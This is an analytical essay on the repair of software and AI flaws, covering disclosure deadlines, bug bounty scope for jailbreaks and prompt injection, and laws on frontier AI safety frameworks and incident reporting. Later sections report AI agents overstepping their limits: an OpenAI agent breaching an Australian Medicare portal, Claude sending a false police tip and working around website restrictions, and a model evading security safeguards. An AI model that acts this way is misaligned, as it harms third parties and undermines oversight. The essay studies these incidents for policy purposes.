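Google Project Zero reported 376 flaws between 2019 and 2021, and vendors had fixed 351 of them (93%) by February 2022, according to *SoK*, a review by Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) of how AI is changing the search for software flaws. The 93% includes fixes made after the 90-day limit. A report can also close without a fix, and Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025* has separate labels for flaws that a vendor won't fix and for behaviour that the vendor considers intended.

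Fixing a flaw before announcing it also seems to be normal outside Project Zero. Heng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures*, studied 312 flaws in Java software. For 86% of them, a fix came out before the announcement, and only seven had no fix. Where the announcement came first, the fix followed ten days later on average. The 86% may be slightly too high, because the researchers assumed the fix had come first unless the announcement said otherwise.

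Some flaws take far longer to disclose, though often not because they are hard to fix. In *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects*, Sridharkumar, Al Hajj Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) studied 20,951 flaws that had left traces on the code-sharing site GitHub before their official publication. For 15.4% of them, more than a year passed between the first trace and publication. In a sample of 94 of these cases, the median time to patch was 9 days, but the median time to public disclosure was 619 days.

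The most common causes were late reports to the US flaw database, misjudgements of how serious a flaw was, and projects without active maintainers. An unannounced fix helps only the users who happen to update. A disclosure deadline can be useful even when the vendor fixes the flaw quickly, because it also limits how long the vendor can stay silent.

### Orders from governments

Governments can order repairs directly. In November 2021 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, began requiring civilian federal agencies to fix each flaw on its list of exploited flaws by a date it sets. The order applies to organisations that use software, whereas Project Zero's deadline applies to those that write it. The time allowed for a repair starts when CISA lists the flaw. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy count 287 entries on the list's first day, and attackers had presumably been using many of those flaws for a long time.

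It is hard to know how much the order has sped up agencies' fixes. CISA lists a flaw only when it has reliable evidence of an attack, and many organisations would hurry to fix such a flaw anyway. A fair test would compare agencies with similar organisations that the order does not cover, before and after it took effect. Abbasi's figures on how slowly organisations fix listed flaws don't show the order's effect, because they come from customers of a security company, many of whom the order does not cover.

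Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU to tell the authorities when they learn that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. They must send a first warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days after a fix becomes available.

The last of these limits depends on the fix, so a manufacturer that has no fix can meet its reporting duties while the flaw stays open. The act's broader duty to repair flaws without delay applies only from December 2027. The reports will at least give the authorities a date when each manufacturer knew of an attack. Public records of exploited flaws do not even include the date the vendor received a report, although one of the data formats Bonhomme and Dulaunoy used has a field for it.

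### Repair times as AI finds more flaws

AI systems have become very good at finding software flaws, and the number of published flaws has risen sharply. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 new entries in the international list of flaws from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Only about 2.5% of the 2026 entries list an AI system as the finder, but most list no tool at all, so the true share could be far higher.

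Vendors with public records have mostly kept up with reports so far. In a sample of 1,417 reports from the Zero Day Initiative, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. None of the credits in this sample names an AI system, so it mainly shows whether a surge of reports from elsewhere has slowed down ordinary ones. The most recent quarter had a median of 148 days, which is above the 120-day limit and the highest in the series. That figure covers only six weeks and 28 fixed cases, so it could be chance.

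Lbath and colleagues conclude that vendors have kept meeting the deadline. That reading is generous, because with a median of 119 days, almost half of the cases could have taken longer than 120 days.

Google's Chrome team has done better, taking a median of 50 days to fix flaws reported by outsiders between 2020 and 2023, and 36 to 45 days in 2026. For reports that named an AI system as the finder, the median was 16 to 26 days. AI tools may supply better evidence with each report, or they may find flaws that are easier to fix.

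In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) studied the large US organisations that Anthropic gave early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws. The comparison group was mainly Chinese technology firms, which could not use the model. Firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed relative to that group, and took no longer than before to fix reported flaws. However, these are some of the richest software companies in the world, and they were mostly looking for flaws in code that their own staff could repair.

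Volunteer projects are in a different position. Lbath and colleagues compared how reports from several programmes reached the people who had to act on them.

| Programme | Reported | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, built into projects' own testing (within 90 days) | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
| Project Zero, selected reports | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| Big Sleep, Google's AI system, selected reports | 87 | 82 | 94% |
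| syzbot, automatic Linux reports (within 90 days) | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
| Anthropic, after review by an outside firm | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |

Anthropic's figures come from its public ledger of AI-found flaws and total 629 fixes for 5,087 reports, or 12%. A review by the security firm VulnCheck counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The two counts may use different dates or definitions of "fixed".

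Both fix rates are low, but many of Anthropic's reports are recent, and the programmes also differ in how serious and reliable their reports are. Syzbot sent reports in bulk to the Linux developers before language models could find flaws, and most of those stayed open too, so AI is not the only cause.

A deadline works badly when the vendor lacks the means to meet it. Suppose a volunteer maintainer receives 50 valid reports on the same day and can fix five a month. After 90 days, the volunteer has fixed 15 flaws and the finder publishes the other 35. More pressure would not help this volunteer much, but working patches from the finder might. Anyone who uses AI to find flaws in bulk should therefore probably limit their reports to what the maintainers can handle, or help with the repairs.

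### Why repair times leave out the worst cases

The medians for the Zero Day Initiative leave out flaws that were still open when the count ended. Even if the median for the 165 fixed flaws among Anthropic's direct reports were a week, 95% of those reports would still be open.

Rapid growth makes this problem worse. Suppose half the reports take 20 days to fix and the other half take 80, so the true average is 50 days. A programme sent ten reports 100 days ago and, after adopting an AI tool, another 100 reports 30 days ago.

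| | Fixed after 20 days | Fixed after 80 days | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 old reports | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 100 recent reports | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The 60 fixed reports took an average of 25 days, half the true figure, although nobody has become any faster. This effect could explain some of Chrome's quick response to AI-credited reports, because their number has grown so fast that most are recent. The Kaplan–Meier method would correct for the effect, but researchers could use it only if vendors or finders also published the dates of reports that are still open. Project Zero's new list includes these dates for its own reports.

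### Whether disclosure helps attackers

The main objection to publishing flaws is that attackers read the details too, and many users are slow to patch, as the Apache research showed. Project Zero publishes the details 30 days after a fix, but in the study by Nappa and colleagues, a typical patch took 45 days to reach half of the vulnerable machines.

Publishing a flaw that has no fix is more dangerous still. Suppose vendors take 200 days to fix a flaw when there is no deadline. With a 90-day deadline, most take 80 days, but m out of every 100 flaws still take 200. Let a secret flaw cause one unit of expected harm a day, and a public flaw without a fix cause k units. The deadline reduces the total harm if

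80(100 − m) + m(90 + 110k) < 20,000

| Flaws that miss the deadline (m) | The deadline helps if k is below |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 109 |
| 5 in 100 | 22 |
| 20 in 100 | 5 |

The deadline is therefore a good idea if vendors nearly always meet it, but it can do harm if they often miss it. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite an older study of 18 flaws that attackers were exploiting before disclosure, which found that attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times once the flaws were public. That was the largest rise, and even many extra attacks may do little damage to machines with good defences, but the finding suggests that k can be high. However, users who know about a flaw can sometimes protect themselves without a patch, for example by switching off the affected feature.

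Supporters of disclosure can reply that secrecy protects users less than it seems to. Attackers can find a flaw by comparing the patched code with the old code. Lbath and colleagues cite a demonstration in which Mythos Preview used public patches to write working attacks on browsers within hours. Withholding a written description for 30 days doesn't stop anyone with such a tool, although it may slow less capable attackers.

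Secret fixes can leak even earlier in open-source projects. Linux developers normally discuss changes on public mailing lists but prepare security fixes in private. In *The Sound of Silence*, Ramsauer, Bulwahn and colleagues (2020) looked for changes in the public code that nobody had discussed on those lists. Over seven months they found 29 such changes that fixed 12 security flaws. An attacker using their method would have learned of the flaws between 2 and 179 days before they were disclosed.

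AI also makes it more likely that two people find the same flaw. By one estimate that Lbath and colleagues cite, the chance that someone else finds a secret flaw was once about 5.7% a year, or roughly 1.4% over a 90-day deadline. If AI raised the rate tenfold, the chance over 90 days would be about 13%. This strengthens the case for shorter deadlines, although vendors sometimes struggle to meet even the present ones.

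The attacks on record don't yet show that more disclosure has helped attackers. For flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of their publication, the median time from publication to listing was between two and five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Mosk found that the share of flaws attacked within a month fell by about two thirds at the firms with early access to Mythos. That fall overstates the improvement, because doubling the number of disclosed flaws would halve the share even if attackers exploited the same number as before. But if more disclosure helped attackers, we would expect the number of exploited flaws to rise, and it did not. Mosk measured vendors' repairs, not whether users installed them, so the users who are slowest to install them may still be at risk.

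### Which AI flaws developers want to hear about

A disclosure deadline can work for AI only if the developer accepts reports of the flaw. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products, drawn from lists by the market research firm Gartner. They found no public way to report a flaw at 36% of the companies. Another 40% ran a bug bounty, which pays for valid reports, and most of the rest accepted reports without paying. Only 18% mentioned AI-specific flaws, compared with almost half of the companies that build the underlying models.

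The table shows how many policies explicitly accepted or excluded certain types of flaw.

| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by questioning it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model reads) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements) | 1 | 6 |

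Companies were most willing to accept reports of flaws that threaten their customers' data or their own intellectual property. They were least willing to accept reports of false statements and of jailbreaks, which may mainly harm people who are not customers. This could be because companies cared most about their own losses, or because they preferred flaws that their engineers can repair. The policies give some support to the second explanation. OpenAI excluded some problems because they "cannot be fixed directly", and Google said that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. Google also argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, but what the user does with the answer may affect other people.

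A company can exclude a problem from its bounty and still address it elsewhere. Google sends reports about abuse to a separate programme, and Anthropic pays for universal jailbreaks in a special one. Companies have also been updating their policies quickly. At least twenty made AI-related changes in 2024, so these counts, which run to August 2025, may already understate what companies accept. The counts are also small, because most of the 264 companies had said nothing about AI flaws.

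About 65% of the policies that mentioned AI said how quickly the company would respond to a report or resolve it, compared with 31% of the other policies. But a quick reply doesn't protect anyone by itself. The companies also set these timetables themselves, so they can extend them more easily than an outside finder's deadline when a repair becomes inconvenient.

### What counts as fixing a model

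A programmer can often point to the lines of code that cause a software flaw. After changing them, the programmer reruns the attack from the report and checks that it fails and that the program still works. One study that Lbath and colleagues cite found that about 7% of 4,080 security fixes left part of the flaw in place, but the finder can usually check the repair and agree that the flaw has gone.

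A jailbreak has no single faulty line of code that a developer can correct. The developer can train the model to refuse the reported prompt, but a different wording may still get through. The same prompt can also fail nine times and succeed on the tenth, because a model's output is usually partly random. "Fixed" could therefore mean that the model refused the reported prompt when it was retested, that it refuses that prompt every time, or that it also refuses reworded versions.

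| Claim | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The reported prompt no longer works | Repeat it many times |
| The method no longer works | Try new wordings and new harmful requests |
| The method fails throughout the product | Test every model version and way of reaching it |
| The repair lasts | Repeat the tests after each update |

Suppose a jailbreak works in 40% of attempts, and a repair cuts this to 2%. An attacker now needs an average of 50 attempts instead of two or three, but someone who makes 50 independent attempts still has a 64% chance of at least one success. If the developer blocks accounts after ten suspicious attempts, the chance falls to 18% for attackers who can't easily open new accounts. Whether the flaw counts as fixed then depends on the account checks as well as the model.

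A useful deadline for AI flaws would need a definition of a successful repair, set in advance, such as a success rate below 1% on new versions of the attack. Anthropic's retrained classifier for Fable 5 met a standard like this for one technique. The developer should also publish how many harmless requests the repair blocks, because a model could pass any such test by refusing everything.

The developer also has to know where the flaw occurs. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *FLARE-AI* that Claude has many versions and settings, and that people can reach it through a website, a direct connection for programmers or another company's product. Developers told them that a report should give the exact model and version, how the user reached it and the user's location. Most of the 12 reporting systems they compared asked only for the model's name or left the rest to an open text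 box.

### One report for several developers

A jailbreak often works on models from several companies. Whoever finds one has to work out which companies to tell and fill in a different form for each. The longest form in the comparison had 53 fields and the shortest had seven. Only three of the 12 reporting systems let people report anonymously, and eight coordinated with other organisations. Longpre and colleagues also found that many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting systems.

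They developed FLARE-AI to solve this problem, after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. It is an online form with six required fields, and it shows further questions only when earlier answers make them relevant. The finder can download the finished report or have the system send it to several developers, coordinators and public databases at once. This makes reporting easier, but a developer that receives the report can still do nothing about it. Such forms can make a deadline fairer by giving every affected company the same time to respond.

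A disclosure deadline would in one respect suit AI models that run on the developer's own servers better than ordinary software, because attackers could not exploit users who are slow to install a repair. But the published method may still work on a competitor's model, or on downloaded copies that nobody can recall. For a serious jailbreak, it would therefore be safer to publish only what Project Zero now publishes in the first week: the developer, the product, the date of the report and whether the flaw is still open. The method could go only to the affected companies and to testers who can check the repair.

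That would also create a record of how long AI developers take to fix flaws, which would be far more informative than their policies. The best evidence Piao and colleagues cite comes from one team, which told several companies that invisible characters in a text could mislead their language models. Most of the companies had not fixed the problem at the time. A single case can't show how common this is, or whether developers have improved since. Legal duties to report incidents may not supply the missing evidence, because a jailbreak that a researcher finds before anyone is hurt may not count as an incident.

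The people who find AI flaws could start such a record without waiting for developers. They know when they reported a flaw and can retest the model every month. If several research groups agreed on a common format and included reports that were still open, they could estimate a half-life for AI flaws in the same way as for software.

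## Laws that make AI developers publish safety plans and report incidents

Researchers who report AI flaws can record how long repairs take, but only for the flaws they find. A developer may know of many others from its own tests and from monitoring its models in use. California and the European Union now require developers of the most capable models to put their safety plans in writing and report serious incidents. New York will do the same from 1 January 2027.

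These laws mostly let developers choose their own safeguards. They could lead developers to more quickly fix useful safeguards that have known weaknesses and remove useless ones. But most of the evidence so far is about the written plans rather than the safeguards.

### What each law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but most of its duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These larger developers must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company decides that a model is dangerous, which safeguards it then adds and how it handles risks from models that only its own staff use. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments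 with each new model.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. The amendments, signed in March 2026, brought it close to California's law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version omits outside audits and whistleblower protections and sets lower fines than first proposed. New York's Department of Financial Services can still write more detailed rules.

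The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses this risk. Developers can show that they comply by signing the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), as OpenAI and Anthropic have, or by other means. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026.

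| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 | In force; enforceable for older models from 2027 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers with revenue over $500 million and a model above 10²⁶ operations | Similar, also based on revenue | Developers of models with systemic risk |
| What they publish | Safety framework, and a report with each new model | As in California | A summary where needed; the full framework goes to the EU's AI Office |
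| Review of the framework | At least yearly | As in California | At least yearly |
| Changes to the framework | New text and a justification within 30 days | As in California | Changelog saying how and why; AI Office gets the update within five business days |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
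| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Fines can be much larger in the EU than in California. A company with $20 billion in revenue could face a $600 million fine in the EU. If a safeguard costs $10 million a year, a fine that size justifies keeping it when the chance of paying the fine exceeds 1.7%. Even if the company were certain to be fined in California, the fine would justify the safeguard only if the state counted ten or more violations. Bad publicity may worry a large company more than the fine does.

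Both American laws mostly make existing practice mandatory. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state bills failed and that those that became law were closer to what companies already did. The laws still changed something, because before SB 53 took effect, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found no framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind. The company said only that it would "aim to share" information with governments in certain dangerous cases.

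### Keeping to an outdated plan

Password expiry rules stayed in contracts and auditors' checklists after the reasons for them had gone. SB 53 creates a similar risk, because the state can fine a large developer that doesn't follow its own framework. For example, a framework might name a biology test that every new model now passes. If staff simply switched to a better test, as Anthropic's staff did with some autonomy tasks before SB 53 existed, the company could be breaking the law.

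However, amending the framework is easy compared with persuading a customer to rewrite a contract. The developer needs nobody's permission and has 30 days to publish and explain the new text.

The requirement to justify changes may be a bigger problem. Like Anthropic's public safeguards reports, it could discourage staff from retiring a useless classifier. The yearly review could correct this, but SB 53 only requires developers to review their frameworks and update them "as appropriate". If developers also had to give the latest evidence that each safeguard works, keeping a useless one would be harder to defend.

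A yearly review is also slow. If faults are found at random times and left until the next review, the average delay is six months. By comparison, Anthropic retrained a classifier in 18 days when the government put pressure on it. Yearly reviews are therefore more likely to help with old tests and rules that nobody complains about than with urgent flaws.

A legal minimum can even lead a developer to promise less frequent reviews. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of developers' safety frameworks. Microsoft used to promise to discuss every six months how its framework might need to improve. Its February 2026 version promises this discussion at least every twelve months, a change Microsoft described as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". The six-monthly discussions may not have achieved much, however.

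### Promising less

A developer can also avoid breaking its plan by making it vague. A promise to run a named test and delay release if the model scores above a given level is easy to check, but a promise to run "appropriate" tests is not. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that it is still legally unclear what counts as violating a framework under SB 53. Cautious lawyers will probably prefer vague promises because they are harder to break.

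Zhu's figures show that developers weaken their promises. Across 12 revisions, seven developers made meaningful changes to 306 existing promises, and 75% of those changes weakened the promise, removed it or moved it to another document. In June 2026, for example, Elon Musk's company xAI dropped a limit on how often its models could give dishonest answers in a test called MASK. The new text refers to risk criteria but gives no number.

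It is not clear that SB 53 caused developers to weaken their promises. The share of changes that weakened a promise was 78% in revisions before the law took effect and 72% afterwards. Google DeepMind had already removed the example of a doubling in the pace of AI progress from one of its thresholds. Some of the changes that weakened promises may also be sensible, such as dropping a test that no longer works.

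Zhu also checked whether readers could learn about each change from the developer's own account of the revision. This was possible for eight of the revisions, which contained 392 significant changes, including new promises.

| How the developer's account treated the change | Share of changes |
|---|---|
| Described it clearly | 36% |
| Mentioned the type of promise, but not what changed | 34% |
| Did not mention it | 30% |

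Developers did not clearly describe 70% of the changes that weakened a promise, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. SB 53's requirement to justify changes has not visibly helped. Developers left 60% of changes without a clear description in the three revisions before the law took effect, and 67% in the five after. That difference could easily be chance, and the later revisions came mostly from different companies, including South Korea's Naver, which the law may not cover.

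Zhu relied heavily on Claude models to classify the changes, and nobody else checked the results by hand. The models' classifications often differed on whether an account described a change clearly or only partly. They matched much more often on whether a promise had become weaker, so the findings about weakened promises are more reliable.

Zhu found no explanation for xAI's revisions to its framework. SB 53 requires a justification for any "material modification" of a framework, and that justification is supposed to be easy to find. Zhu considered 44 of the changes in xAI's June 2026 revision material. This does not prove that xAI broke the law, because SB 53 does not define "material modification".

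A developer can satisfy the law with a general explanation of its changes, such as that it has made its requirements more flexible. Zhu proposes that developers should have to list every significant change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the promise. This would take little work, since the developer already knows what it has rewritten, and it would make it easier to tell whether the developer has fixed a problem in its safety plan or backed away from its promise.

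### Anthropic's two sets of promises

Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet SB 53 and other legal requirements, and kept its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. The table compares the framework with the version of the policy in force since July (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026).

| | Compliance framework | Responsible Scaling Policy |
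|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage and loss of control; harmful manipulation | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned models; automated research |
| What counts as a catastrophe | SB 53's definition: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Threats to humanity's existence or to the stability of global systems |
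| Main promises | Test models against levels of risk, protect their weights and respond to incidents | Maintain or improve existing protections against weapons misuse, publish Risk Reports and pursue public safety goals |
| If Anthropic breaks a promise | Fine of up to $1 million per violation in California | Mainly damage to its reputation |

The compliance framework covers more dangers, but Anthropic's more ambitious goals are in the voluntary policy. This separation helps protect those goals, because Anthropic's lawyers would have good reason to remove them if the state could fine the company for missing them. But the public may assume the law protects promises that Anthropic can drop whenever it likes. In its December announcement, Anthropic said the law would ensure that developers' transparency practices "can't be abandoned quietly later". Two months later it dropped its promise to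 pause, and SB 53 did not prevent this. Anthropic did so openly, but Zhu found that its announcement did not clearly describe 58 of the policy revision's 86 significant changes.

Anthropic's promise about security audits became vaguer as it moved from the voluntary policy to the compliance framework. The policy described the planned audits in detail, including regular tests by well-known outside experts, until Anthropic removed that passage in February 2026. The closest text in the framework says that security controls "are regularly tested and independently reviewed". California can now enforce the promise, but a violation would be harder to prove.

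The duty to follow a published plan has not stopped Anthropic from revising its compliance framework, which it did three times in the framework's first seven months. It changed its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons in its voluntary policy on 26 May and in the compliance framework on 8 June. It updated its threshold for automated research in the voluntary policy on 8 July and in the compliance framework on 24 July. The compliance framework therefore lagged the voluntary policy by about two weeks each time. Anthropic wanted to make these changes, so they don't show how quickly it would adopt a burdensome new safeguard.

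The compliance framework lists its changes, but when Zhu collected the documents, Anthropic had removed the three earlier versions from its website, so readers could not check the list against the old text.

### When the reporting deadline starts

SB 53 requires AI developers to report "critical safety incidents". Most types of incident it covers involve death, injury or catastrophic damage. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The incident in September, when an internal OpenAI model got round security safeguards, might qualify, but only if the model used deception.

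A jailbreak that a researcher reports before anyone is hurt would not normally count as a reportable incident, and neither would a test showing that a classifier has stopped working. The law will therefore reveal few faulty safeguards before they cause harm.

The deadline also depends on what the developer knows. California gives the developer 15 days after it discovers an incident. New York allows only 72 hours, but they start when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, according to a memo by Governor Hochul reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). For a serious cybersecurity breach, the EU's Code allows five days after the developer learns that its model was involved.

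Suppose a model breaks into a computer system on 1 July. The developer notices on 25 August and decides on 10 September that the event meets the legal definition of an incident.

| | Deadline starts | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| EU | 25 August | 30 August |
| California | 25 August | 9 September |
| New York, if it follows the memo | 10 September | 13 September |

New York's report would be due last, even though New York sets the shortest time limit. None of the deadlines depends on when the break-in happened, so a developer that monitors its models poorly gets more time to report. It would be better if the laws also required a minimum level of monitoring, which developers need for their own security too.

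Fear of punishment could also make staff slow to call something an incident. The European Commission has tried to reduce that fear by making clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The law firm says it is not yet clear whether this will hold in practice.

SB 53's protections for employees may reveal more about faulty safeguards than its incident reports do. Large developers must let staff who work on the risks covered by the law raise concerns anonymously, and must update them every month on what the company has done. Developers must also report the concerns to directors and senior officers at least quarterly, leaving out any who are accused. This creates a dated record that the people in charge knew about a problem, which is needed to tell whether they kept a faulty safeguard because they didn't know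 it was failing or because they had no incentive to fix it. The record is private, but it could matter in a lawsuit.

### Two incidents that took months to report

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for data on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Australia's prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

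In July, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police marked the tip as spam and later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Both developers were already subject to SB 53, but it probably did not require a report of either incident.

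| | Medicare portal | Police tip |
|---|---|---|
| California | Probably no report, since the effects were minor | Probably no report, since nobody was hurt |
| New York, had its law applied | Probably no report if its definition matches California's | Probably no report |
| EU | Possibly a report within five days, if the breach counts as serious | Probably no report |

The answer for Medicare could change if the agent deceived OpenAI to escape its controls. It is unclear whether the EU's rules would cover an incident in Australia. California's reporting duty might not apply to the police tip, because Haiku may have been trained with too little computing power to count as a frontier model. The law encourages, but does not require, reports about smaller models.

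Even a report might not have helped the people affected. Under California's law, it would go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps such reports confidential, and under the EU's, to European authorities. Only California's 24-hour rule requires a developer to tell whichever authority is appropriate for the incident, and it applies only when someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury. A separate duty to notify the owner of any system that a model enters or misuses would have covered both cases.

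Two incidents can't show how quickly developers usually report. These two became public partly because the delays were embarrassing. A developer would also probably notice a disaster sooner. It is also unclear how much of each delay came before the company noticed the problem. If Anthropic took seven weeks to notice the false tip and one week to report it, a 15-day limit would have made no difference.

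Anthropic took the broader step of suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, though none of these laws clearly required it. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports the suspension and describes several cases of Claude working around restrictions on real websites. The suspension limits the harm while the company looks for a fix, but it also makes the evaluations less realistic.

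### Federal pressure without a federal law

The United States has no federal equivalent of SB 53. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice. The government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

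Early access could help the government find a weak safeguard before the public can use the model. But delaying the release would keep an older model in use for longer, which is a disadvantage if the new model has better safeguards. A check before release also does not detect a safeguard that stops working later. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so it is hard to tell whether the checks have led to any repairs.

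A federal law could also replace the state ones. According to CSIS, the US government wants a national framework that overrides state rules, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is using its existing powers to investigate AI developers. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began in the summer. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). A subpoena is a demand for evidence and does not mean that either company broke the law.

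### Advertising a safeguard that does not work

Under US law, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices, even if the company did not intend to mislead anyone. The company must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim when it makes the claim.

Suppose a developer advertises that its classifier blocks 95% of jailbreaks, but a new internal test shows that it blocks only 60% of recent ones. If the developer keeps advertising the 95% figure, the test report could become evidence against it. The developer can repair the classifier, correct the claim or stop making it. Deception law therefore penalises a company for the difference between what it knows and what it tells customers, which a fine for a missing safeguard would not do.

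Unfortunately, the easiest response is often to say less. A competitor that never publishes a catch rate and only promises to "take safety seriously" has made no claim that anyone can test. If both companies' classifiers get worse at the same rate, the company that published a figure faces the greater legal risk. Staff might also avoid writing frank reports about a weak safeguard if they expect investigators to read them. Avoiding the tests would be a poor defence, since an old result may no longer be a reasonable basis for the company's published claim.

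SB 53 reduces this problem in two ways. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. An honest and reasonable estimate that turns out to be wrong should therefore not violate the ban, though the exemption does not apply to the FTC's investigation. The law also requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, so they can't respond by saying nothing, but they can still choose how much detail to give.

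Developers can reduce the risk themselves by stating the date and the test behind each claim. The statement that a classifier blocked 95% of a particular set of attacks in January remains true after attackers improve. But using it in advertisements would still be misleading once the developer knows that the classifier has become much worse.

Consumer protection law is also limited because it mainly concerns what companies tell their customers. A customer who wants a dangerous answer is not deceived when the safeguard fails, and anyone that customer goes on to harm may never have read the developer's claims.

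### Early signs of compliance

There is little evidence yet on whether these laws change what developers do. One early study, *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026), looked at Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, about a month after some of the AI Act's transparency duties began. It found 1,394 pages that mentioned the act. In 1,128 of them, the mention was a short statement on compliance or responsibility, usually about who had to comply rather than how. Some publishers wrongly believed that the act did not apply to them. But a publisher can comply without naming the act, and most of these publishers are not the companies with the most capable models.

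*California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026), published by Stanford Law School, criticises SB 53 for requiring developers to disclose what they plan to do without verifying that they do it. The criticism is largely fair, since the law requires no outside audit. However, the state can fine a developer for failing to follow its published framework, so those plans have some legal force.

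California will start publishing a yearly summary of incident reports in January 2027. The summary will combine the reports without naming developers, so readers won't be able to compare them. If it lists no incidents, there may have been none, or developers may have missed them or decided that they didn't meet the definition.

The summary is also unlikely to show how long repairs take. The law requires the state's reporting form to include the date of the incident, but not when the developer discovered or fixed the problem. IRMI, an insurance publisher, lists the same required fields for New York's form. Reports under the EU's Code should include more, such as when the incident began and ended and what the developer did in response, but they go to the authorities and not to the public.

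Adding the dates of discovery and repair to the American forms would let officials measure how long repairs took without revealing how an attack worked. Officials would still need a comparison to tell whether the laws had made repairs faster. That comparison would be hard to make because few developers are large enough to be covered and nobody collected these dates before the laws took effect.
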